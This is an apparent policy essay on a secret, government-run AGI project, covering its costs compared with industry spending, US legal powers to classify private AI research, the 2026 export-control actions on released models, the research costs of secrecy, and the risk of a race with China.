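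Scientific American noted that the order came without a budget. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan (2026), *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). On the day of the announcement, the president's science adviser acknowledged that total federal spending on science was still due to fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In October the Energy Department announced another round of project awards, worth $159 million (Graham (2026), *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

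The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) also claims billions of dollars in partnerships with companies. But a year after the launch, the mission's director, Darío Gil, was still asking Congress for more money, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil also denied reports that the department had diverted other research funds to Genesis.

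In September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Such cooperation falls far short of the government taking over their research.

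### The sums

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. The inflation-adjusted figure understates the effort, because the American economy was much smaller then. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) put the cost at about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, which they equate to $100 billion today. In an economy of about $31 trillion, 0.4 percent is closer to $120 billion. The 0.4 percent figure is also for the peak year, 1944, and the average from 1942 to 1945 was nearer 0.25 percent.

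For comparison, the table uses the capital spending that the largest technology companies reported to investors for 2025. Amazon spent about $131 billion, Microsoft $118 billion (including leases), Alphabet $91 billion and Meta $72 billion. The 2026 figures are forecasts that three of them gave at the start of the year, which were about $200 billion for Amazon, $175–185 billion for Alphabet and $115–135 billion for Meta.

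| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | About $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
| The same share of today's economy | About $120 billion a year | 0.4% |
| Four technology companies, 2025 | About $410 billion | 1.3% |
| Three of them, early forecasts for 2026 | $490–520 billion | 1.6% |
| Genesis Mission, commitments by July 2026 | Over $5 billion | 0.02% |

The four companies don't report how much of this spending is for AI. The total includes Amazon's warehouses, servers that all four buy for ordinary cloud computing, and construction in other countries. But even if only half of the 2025 total went to AI, the companies spent about 1.7 times what a new Manhattan Project would cost in its peak year. At its forecast rate for 2026, Amazon would spend as much as the whole Genesis commitment in nine days.

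The nuclear arms race as a whole is a closer match. In an October 2026 Financial Times column, the historian Adam Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. That averages about $200 billion a year in today's money, half of what the four companies invested in 2025.

The government could afford to match the companies if Congress treated AGI as a wartime emergency. So far, government spending has not come close. A project that added $120 billion a year to private investment would make a difference but would not dominate the field as the Army dominated atomic research in 1944.

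### What pooling would add

Supporters can reply that a government project could be valuable without outspending the companies. Kuiken told Axios that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies. The companies would still supply most of the chips and staff, and the government would bring them together, protect the work and decide how to use it. Aschenbrenner's "Project" follows the same logic.

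Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how large a training run a national project could manage. It assumed that the government would spend the same share of GDP as Apollo did at its peak, which it put at about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion a year, and would concentrate the chips on a single model. By the end of 2027, the project could have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, drawing about 7.4 gigawatts of power. It could then train a model using around 2 × 10²⁹ computing operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. If spending instead matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, the training run would be roughly half that size.

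The companies are already investing more than Epoch's hypothetical project would, but they don't put it all into one model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. If that doubled every nine months, in line with sales of new computing power, OpenAI would have about 11 million by the end of 2027, or 40 percent of what the project would have.

Having 2.5 times as much computing power is worth about four months of progress, according to the formula from the previous section. Parrack's figures give a similar answer. If each country pooled its own chips, the lead from chips alone would grow from about six months to ten, and by more if China did not respond.

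Adding those four months to a lead of four to nine months might bring it to the one to two years that Aschenbrenner wanted for safety. But the government would gain the full four months only if it could take the chips away from paying customers and merge the companies without losing time.

A merged project would waste less effort, since Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly solved the same problems at about the same time. But the country would have no competing project to fall back on. When failed training runs and other setbacks delayed OpenAI in 2026, other American companies carried on. A single project with the same problems could lose much of what it had gained by pooling. The Manhattan Project guarded against this by pursuing five ways of making fissile material at once. An AGI project could also back several approaches, but each would then have fewer chips.

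Security is a better reason for a government project. Protecting model weights against the strongest states probably requires government help, and a project could keep its best model on an isolated network with no customers. But the government could provide much of that help without merging the companies. It could vet their staff, test their defenses and build secure data centers for them, as Nevo proposed.

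The case for government authority depends on whom people trust. Kuiken said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. But if the United States is ahead, the more immediate choice is between the American government and American companies. Gibbons, a nuclear policy scholar, worries about the power individuals hold in both. The president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is a useful warning against such concentrated power. A government project could take decisions about releasing models away from the companies, but it might just give them to the president unless Congress or the courts had a share in them.

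### Enclosing an industry

When the Army took over atomic research in 1942, nobody was selling a product based on fission, and there were no shareholders to compensate. Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project also worked through contracts with industry, and DuPont and Union Carbide did run plants under contract. But the government paid for those plants, owned them and took everything they produced, and the companies had no other customers for plutonium.

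Tooze develops this contrast in the column and in a newsletter, *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026). In this account, the Manhattan Project was a model of government industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of the private business of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for AI from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as costs rose. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that canceling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, but stopping the AI boom might.

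This makes secrecy harder. Companies need investors, and publicly traded companies have to tell shareholders how much they are spending and what might go wrong. The Manhattan Project could hide its budget from most of Congress, but anyone can work out the scale of American AI investment from company accounts. An AGI project that Congress had to debate and fund would be public before it began, so China would not have to infer its existence from missing papers, as Flerov did with the American bomb project.

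Selling to customers is a bigger problem. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. Selling a model lets rivals distill it and puts its weights in internet-connected data centers, so a secret project would have to delay releasing its best models or keep them off the market.

Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies because they expect the companies to sell something. If secrecy ended those sales, the government would have to replace much of the money. Replacing half of the roughly $500 billion that three companies planned to invest in 2026 would cost about $250 billion a year. That is fifty times the Genesis commitments and, as a share of GDP, twice the Manhattan Project's peak. Supporters' claim that a government project doesn't have to match private spending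 therefore holds only if the companies can keep earning money from AI.

The government could compromise by letting the companies sell older models and bringing only the newest research inside the project. This would keep most of the revenue, especially if the secret models were mainly useful for AI research. But rivals could still learn from the models on sale, and competition would push the companies to release newer ones. The government would have to keep deciding how far the public models should lag behind the secret ones.

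The Manhattan Project brought many foreigners, including Fermi and Fuchs, into a closed system during a war. AI researchers from abroad, by contrast, already work in an open industry, know many of its methods and can take jobs in other countries. A government project that excluded them could push some of them toward the rivals it was trying to keep out. The government's power to force companies and their employees to accept such restrictions depends partly on the law.

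Tooze's argument is strongest as an explanation of why governments have avoided a takeover, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible. A serious attack or accident could make investors' losses seem less important. But the longer the government waits, the more investors and customers it would have to deal with.

### Apollo instead

Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want a large national program modeled on Apollo, which was public and run by civilians, rather than on the Manhattan Project. Their main reason is that AGI would be useful in almost every field, so the country that applied it best would benefit more than the one that invented it. A secret military project would be poorly suited to spreading it through the economy.

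They also think secrecy would reduce public trust. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with the bomb helped turn people against it. A contest between giant state projects might also favor China, which planned to build 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

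Their program would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for research that companies neglect. It would also build power plants and shared datasets, and use diplomacy to avoid a military race. Apollo may be a misleading name, because these aims have no single, obvious endpoint like the Moon landing. By Chessen and Martell's own figures, Apollo also cost about as much as the Manhattan Project relative to GDP, so private companies would outspend a new Apollo just as easily.

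Chessen and Martell's proposal still involves some secrecy. They expect that training a model could cost $100 billion by 2027, and they want the government to help protect such models from theft. They object to keeping the knowledge behind AI secret because they think it has spread too far since 2017 for secrecy to work. Their distinction between models and knowledge fits the evidence on weights and ideas.

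Their plan would do less to preserve a decisive lead. Helping American businesses use AI would make the country richer, but selling them the best models would also give rivals a chance to copy those models. Chessen and Martell accept that risk because they doubt AGI would be a "wonder weapon" that gave its first owner a decisive advantage. If they are wrong, a few months of exclusive access could matter more than years of wider use.

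## Can the US government classify private AI research?

The US government can classify research it conducts or funds, but private companies fund most frontier AI research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that no federal agency has the authority to classify this privately funded research. Mark and Scher consider classification a sound policy, so they had little reason to understate the government's powers.

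Several laws do restrict private information in particular circumstances.

| Legal tool | What it covers | Does it reach privately funded AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons and fissile material | Only if the research reveals such data |
| Ordinary classification | Information the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce | Only under a government contract |
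| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions described in patent applications | Only if the company applies for a patent |
| Export controls | Goods, software and unpublished technology going to foreigners | Yes, until the company publishes it |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for defense orders, and information about industry | It can secure chips and reports, but not secrecy |

### What the existing laws can do

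The Atomic Energy Act, first passed as the McMahon Act in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, reaches furthest into private research. It covers all information on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, and on the production of fissile material, unless the government has declassified it. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory.

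In 1969, the physicist Keith Brueckner was working with a private company, KMS Industries, on using lasers to produce energy from nuclear fusion. When he applied for three patents, officials told him his ideas were classified because weapons scientists had already had them. He filed a dozen more applications, and according to Jeremy Bernstein the two sides eventually compromised. Such cases are rare. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the government had used its power to classify private work only once, then issued a correction after a current and a former head of the Energy Department's classification office each recalled another case.

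The Atomic Energy Act could apply to an AI model that worked out secret details of a nuclear bomb. But it doesn't cover a better way to train a language model, because that isn't data about nuclear weapons.

Ordinary classification is based on a presidential order, and information stays unclassified until an official decides to classify it. The official must expect disclosure to damage national security, and the information must belong to a listed category, such as military plans or cryptology (Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*). The information must also be the government's own, which includes work that contractors do for it. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002), the Manhattan Project was the first American project to impose such controls on large numbers of people at private companies and universities.

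A new AGI project could do the same, and its staff could sign away their freedom to publish. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval. The joint venture Aschenbrenner imagined would therefore need no new classification law, as long as the companies really joined voluntarily.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can bind inventors who have never taken public money. If officials think publishing a patent application would harm national security, the government can order the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year at a time. But a company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. AI companies already have a commercial reason not to apply, since a patent would reveal the method to competitors.

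Export controls are the closest thing the government has to a power to classify private AI research. They cover unpublished technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States, other than a permanent resident, counts as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department could in principle add advanced training methods to its control list and require companies to get a license before sharing them with Chinese researchers. But American employees could still share the methods with each other, and the rules generally exempt published information, so a company could end the restriction by posting the methods on its website.

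The Defense Production Act is the source of the "DX rating" that the USCC wanted for AI equipment. It also lets the president forbid hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked. Mark and Scher think a generous reading of the Act might let the government require cloud companies to serve approved customers first. They don't think the Act could justify banning publication, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies.

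Courts have also become less willing to let agencies stretch old laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI regulation raises such a question.

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

Even a clear law could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", which means blocking speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

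Publishers had not always resisted government censorship. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission insisted that *Scientific American* destroy several thousand copies of an issue in which the physicist Hans Bethe discussed the hydrogen bomb. Jeremy Bernstein, who knew Bethe, says the article contained nothing secret. The commission thought that having someone like Bethe write about the subject was revealing in itself.

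In 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced together his account from public sources and interviews. The magazine fought the request, but the judge blocked the article, reasoning that some information is destructive enough to endanger "the right of life itself". About six months later a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing similar material. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article.

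This is the only case in which a court has directly considered whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment. The ruling suggests that extreme danger can justify silencing someone who has never held a security clearance. But it doesn't bind other courts, and no higher court reviewed it. The judge also had a specific law to apply and a weapon whose power nobody doubted. Even with those advantages, the government could stop only the people it had sued, but someone else had the same information.

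Some AI discoveries might meet Stewart's test. If a company wanted to publish the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026, the government could argue that attackers would use them at once. A cheaper training method is a much harder case, because it would harm the United States only after a rival had trained a model with it and used that model dangerously. The secrets that Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect are therefore among the hardest to suppress by court order.

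### Cryptography from the 1970s to the 1990s

The government has tried to control academic computer science before. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) had little competition in cryptography. Then university researchers began publishing important results, and in 1977 an NSA employee warned their professional society that the researchers might be breaking arms export laws. The researchers presented their work anyway. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on patent applications for two encryption devices, but it withdrew both orders after protests.

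A House committee's *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (December 1980) examined these disputes alongside atomic secrecy and secret patents. The NSA settled for asking researchers to send it their papers before publication. This arrangement resembled Breit's wartime committee, except that it operated in peacetime and researchers could ignore the NSA's advice.

The dispute reached the courts in the 1990s, when export rules treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a license. A district court ruled in 1996 that his source code, the version that people write and read, was speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999, but then withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about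 code that Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to publish, but added that judges should consider what the code can do. The government had loosened its rules by then, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

The government lost control of cryptography research long before it gave up controlling encryption products. For much of the 1990s, export rules required American companies to sell weaker encryption abroad than at home. A few large companies that want to stay in business are easier to police than everyone who might write a paper.

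Mark and Scher expect courts to draw a similar line for AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable code and discuss with each other, but probably not model weights, which are machine instructions that nobody can read. Their closest comparison for weights is compiled code, the machine-readable version of a program. The comparison seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle the matter because the appeals court in Bernstein's case left open whether compiled code is speech.

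The government has a stronger case when it restricts what people may give to particular foreigners. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as resolving conflicts. The government did not have to show that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. By the same reasoning, a ban on teaching AI methods to Chinese military laboratories would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing those methods, but it would achieve less, because the laboratories could read whatever American researchers published.

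### What the government did in 2026

In 2026 the government began to control the release of AI models without classifying the research behind them. On June 2 President Trump signed an order on AI and security (*Executive Order 14409*, Federal Register, 2026). It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Three agencies, including the NSA, were to develop classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Classifying the tests would not make the companies' methods any more secret. The order also stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

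Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials seemed to be worried about a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

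The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a license for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one this broadly.

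Finding software flaws does not fit neatly under a power over weapons of mass destruction, but Congress has limited the grounds on which companies can challenge export decisions in court. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that the government and Anthropic reached an agreement on June 30, so no judge had to decide. The models were available again by July 1.

On June 26, without waiting for an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government, and said that officials had requested the limit. The administration approved a general release on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without permission from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, reached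 a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

Mark and Scher had written in 2025 that existing agencies lacked the authority for this kind of control too. They may have been right about the law, but a company facing an immediate order has strong reasons to comply first. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August, but Conner found it still unpublished in October, so companies have to negotiate without public rules. Six have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

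Controlling releases can limit distillation, but Anthropic's older models stayed on the market throughout the June ban. Nothing the government did in 2026 stopped a company from explaining how it had trained a model, or a researcher from taking that knowledge to a new job.

The ban on foreign employees came closest to research secrecy. If it had lasted, it would have divided Anthropic's staff by citizenship. Citizenship is a poor substitute for vetting, since only one of the seven Manhattan Project spies described earlier, Fuchs, was a foreigner.

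### What Congress would have to pass

The government could classify private AI research only if Congress explicitly gave an agency that power. Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model, but its definition of secret information would be difficult to adapt to AI. A hydrogen bomb design has one main use, whereas the same training method can improve a weapons program, a search engine and a medical chatbot. A law covering all research on powerful models would cover much of computer science. Congress could improve the law's chances in court by limiting it to specific unpublished methods and requiring evidence that each was dangerous.

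The agency would also have to work quickly. Under the usual procedure, the White House can take 90 days to review a major proposed rule, the public then gets up to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. Together these steps can take eight months, about as long as China's current lag in AI, and drafting the rule and answering the comments would take more time. Rules on military or foreign affairs can skip the public comments, but Mark and Scher want Congress to write broader exemptions into the law.

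Enforcement would also be awkward. Prosecutors may have to reveal a secret to prove that someone leaked it, as the Army feared in Hiskey's case. Mark and Scher add that AI research takes much less equipment than building nuclear weapons, so officials would have many more people to watch.

Judging by the summary in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none of the three main AI bills before Congress would let the government classify private AI research. All three would let it block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, giving the administration's current practice a legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards.

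The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would intervene most directly in AI research. It would let a Commerce Department center limit how fast a company's models improve, and in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers could slow research but wouldn't keep it secret. The bill would also place government evaluators inside the companies, giving more people access to secrets. Only one Republican supports it so far, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even then, a company without a government contract could publish its training methods.

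## Does secrecy slow the country that imposes it?

If Congress did let the government classify private AI research, the rules would slow American researchers as well as Chinese ones. Their effect on the American lead is the difference:

**lead gained = delay imposed on the rival − delay imposed on oneself**

Suppose strict rules delay the leading Chinese developer by six months and the leading American one by four. The American lead then grows by two months. If the rules delay the American developer by six months too, the lead doesn't change, and if they delay it by eight, the lead shrinks by two. The lead also doesn't change if the American delay is four months but leaks cut the Chinese delay to four.

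The longer secrecy rules last, the less they benefit the leader on balance. If they delay a rival's access to every idea by six months, that delay doesn't grow, but if they slow the leader's research, the leader loses more time each year.

| Leader's research speed under the rules | Progress lost each year | Time until a six-month gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6 months | 10 years |
| 90% | 1.2 months | 5 years |
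| 80% | 2.4 months | 2½ years |
| 67% | 4 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 1 year |

Aschenbrenner hoped to keep 90 percent of America's speed, which would leave the United States better off for five years. At two-thirds speed, the gain would shrink to the two months in the example after one year and disappear six months later.

The table assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers mostly learn from American models, slower American research would slow them too, and the gain would last longer. But if the rules affect only research methods, which account for about 40 percent of progress, a two-month gain in methods would put the leader's models less than one month further ahead.

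### Szilard against Groves

In December 1945 Leo Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the atomic bomb by eighteen months. He said American scientists had failed to realize that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb because the people who knew the relevant facts were in different compartments. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes him as saying, "We did not put two and two together." Szilard thought the Americans should have seen by the fall of 1940 that the separation was possible. They learned it in mid-1941 from British scientists, who had been free to talk to each other.

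That gap of about nine months does not by itself account for eighteen months. It also predates General Groves. The civilian committee that ran the early uranium research adopted strict compartmentalization in June 1940, more than two years before he took over.

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and claimed it made the project more efficient, because people who knew only what their jobs required would "stick to their knitting". This is plausible for the plants, where operators could run machines without knowing what they were making, but less plausible for research. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". Even Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, worried in 1943 that the rules for exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos were too strict.

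James Franck, who had chaired the group that wrote the Franck Report, took a middle view. In September 1945 he conceded that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but said secrecy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Franck is a more convincing witness than Szilard or Groves because he granted the other side's main point, though he did not estimate how much talent or time was lost.

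Groves's decisions suggest he knew security could slow the project. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party, and listed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project", and later admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have approved him. Groves also tolerated Oppenheimer's weekly colloquia, which the Nuclear Museum describes as an exception for the top scientists at Los Alamos. The project may have moved fast partly because Groves was willing to break his own rules.

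Groves was less flexible about Szilard. That June, security officials recommended ending their surveillance of Szilard, but Groves insisted on continuing "despite the barrenness of the results", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government profile.

The secrets the United States managed to keep probably delayed the Soviet bomb by months. If compartmentalization really delayed the American bomb by eighteen months, secrecy may have delayed the American bomb more than the Soviet one. But Stalin made the bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima, so an earlier American bomb might have led to an earlier Soviet one, in which case the monopoly would have lasted less than eighteen months longer. Szilard was more concerned with the war than with the length of the monopoly. He guessed that the United States could have had the bomb by about the spring of 1944, a year before Germany surrendered.

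### What strict rules would cost an AI company

Nobody has published a measurement of how much government-style security would slow an AI company. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were divided over ISL4 and ISL5, the levels meant to stop states. Neither side generally denied that strong security was needed or that it would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption in particular cases. RAND leaves that judgment to the companies. An insight that will be obsolete in a few weeks is unlikely to justify the disruption.

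The most damaging rule for researchers may be the ISL5 ban on working in more than one of the most secret compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban especially hard on AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and Szilard complained about the same problem.

In *Protecting Against Leakers*, written after Edward Snowden's leaks from the NSA, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2013) described some of the ordinary burdens of secrecy. He put the cost of a top-secret clearance at about $4,000, which is trivial for an AI company. The delay in hiring matters more. So does limiting staff to the information they need, because those needs keep changing in a fast-moving organization. Requiring two people for a task can double personnel costs, and a company that can't find more qualified staff would get half as much of that work done. It therefore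 makes sense to save the rule for rare, dangerous steps such as copying model weights.

Secrecy could slow a country most by reducing the number of researchers it can employ. Many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, and the government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. Others would qualify but might not accept limits on travel, having to report their personal relationships or, at ISL5, living on site. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also warns that extreme security could put off top researchers.

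Parrack estimates that research speed grows with roughly the square root of computing power. As a rough estimate, if the same holds for people, a company that lost a third of its researchers would work about 18 percent more slowly, which would use up a six-month gain in less than three years. Losing the best third would be worse. A researcher who left for a Chinese company would both slow the leader and speed up the rival. One who moved to another American company would do much less harm to the national lead, but strict rules for the whole country would remove that option.

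Automation should make these losses less important, because a company that needs fewer people can get clearances for all of them. But the rules would do the most damage before then, while the company still depends on the researchers building those agents.

### Fewer people to object

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake or stop an abuse. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country racing to build superintelligence would have to work quickly, in secret and without public input. The few people in control would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as other states, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

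The Manhattan Project is a mild example of how secrecy weakens oversight. In 1944 it needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and its leaders explained why to seven members of Congress, who all promised their support. The following February, Representative Albert Engel, who had heard rumors of waste, refused to approve more money without an explanation. The Secretary of War and another congressman talked him out of objecting in the House by promising him a visit. In May, Groves gave Engel and four colleagues a guided tour of Oak Ridge, and they went home satisfied, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. They may have been right about the spending, but Groves chose what they saw, and the government had already spent most of the money by then.

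Supporters of secrecy can reply that the government could give inspectors clearances and place them inside the project, as the draft SAFE AI Act would do with evaluators at AI companies. Publishing a model's training method so that independent experts can check its safety also gives the method to rivals. And a private company that controlled superintelligence would threaten democracy as much as a government project would.

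These are good replies to the demand for full publication, but they depend on inspectors who understand the work, see all of it and can stop it. Compartmentalization makes it hard for anyone to see all of the work. A safety researcher trying to explain why a model behaves badly may need to know how several teams trained it, and ISL5 is designed to prevent anyone from knowing that much. Exempting safety researchers would help, but it would also make them the best targets for spies.

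### Would a secret project provoke China?

One purpose of wartime secrecy was to avoid giving Germany a reason to speed up its atomic research. That works only if the rival doesn't know about the project, and China would know about any program that Congress funded openly. Katzke and Futerman think China would discover even a secretly funded project from its energy use, construction, supply chains and staff. Secrecy would then hide the project's progress but not its existence, and China might assume the worst.

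They think anyone who wants to race must believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both beliefs are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It would keep up if it could steal the results, but if secrecy prevented that, it might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished.

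They see three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there is no need to race them.
- It hides its progress, which they consider unlikely.
- Its rivals think they can still win, but then the race is too close to leave any time for safety.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Such a war could destroy the factories that make the advanced chips the American lead depends on.

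Katzke and Futerman assume the two beliefs for the sake of argument. The risk of attack is lower if AI improves gradually, or if the United States wants only a few extra months for safety work rather than military dominance. But someone who rejects the first belief also loses the main reason for wanting a decisive lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) similarly considers how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

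The usual reply is that China will race whatever the United States does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will go ahead. But it will hold back if an agreement can bring the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

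They describe this as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0.) With *p* as the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back if

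*p* > 1/9

The low threshold depends on their low estimate of what a country gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 points, the threshold would be one half, and above 10 points each country would do better to race regardless of what the other did. Aschenbrenner, who thought a safe American victory was possible, would presumably put that payoff much higher.

Secrecy makes each country less sure that the other is holding back, but it doesn't have to rule out an agreement. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity without learning how anyone trains a model, so a country could protect its techniques and still let others check the size of its projects. Hidden data centers would be much harder to reconcile with an agreement.

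Critics also object to Aschenbrenner's language. Scholars use the term "securitization" for when leaders present something as a threat to survival to justify measures that people would normally reject. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied government responses to dangers to all of humanity, such as nuclear weapons and the hole in the ozone layer, and found that they tended to fail when the great powers treated the danger as a matter of national security. Critics of *Situational Awareness* say that it encourages the same failure. Aschenbrenner called his account of the Project descriptive, but they think he is helping to start a race for survival by telling officials that one is coming.

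The criticism is a fair warning, but the evidence for it is limited. Governments may talk about national security because they are already rivals, in which case the rivalry causes both the language and the failure to cooperate. Two and a half years after Aschenbrenner published his forecast, the United States had adopted the slogan of a new Manhattan Project but had not started the AGI project he described.

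### Using a lead to buy time

The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that a developer with a protected lead can give up some of it to work on safety.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But he does not want the United States to fall behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he argued in an earlier essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In a second essay on pacing, published on November 30, he rejected a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

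If the United States must both slow down and stay ahead, its lead limits how much time it can gain. A country six months ahead could stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year and make six months' progress. Either way, it gains six extra months before its rival catches up.

In the opening example, strict rules delayed China by six months and the United States by four, a net gain of two months for the United States. A country that wants to arrive first should care about that net gain. But a country that wants more time for safety before anyone builds a dangerous model should care more about the delay to its rival. China would reach that point six months later than it otherwise would have, so the United States could also take six months longer without losing its place, and the four months it lost aren't necessarily wasted.

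The four months are useful only if safety research continues at full speed while other research slows. Clearances and compartments would slow both. A pause in training larger models would be a better use of those months, because safety researchers could keep working.

Secrecy may also gain far too little time. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

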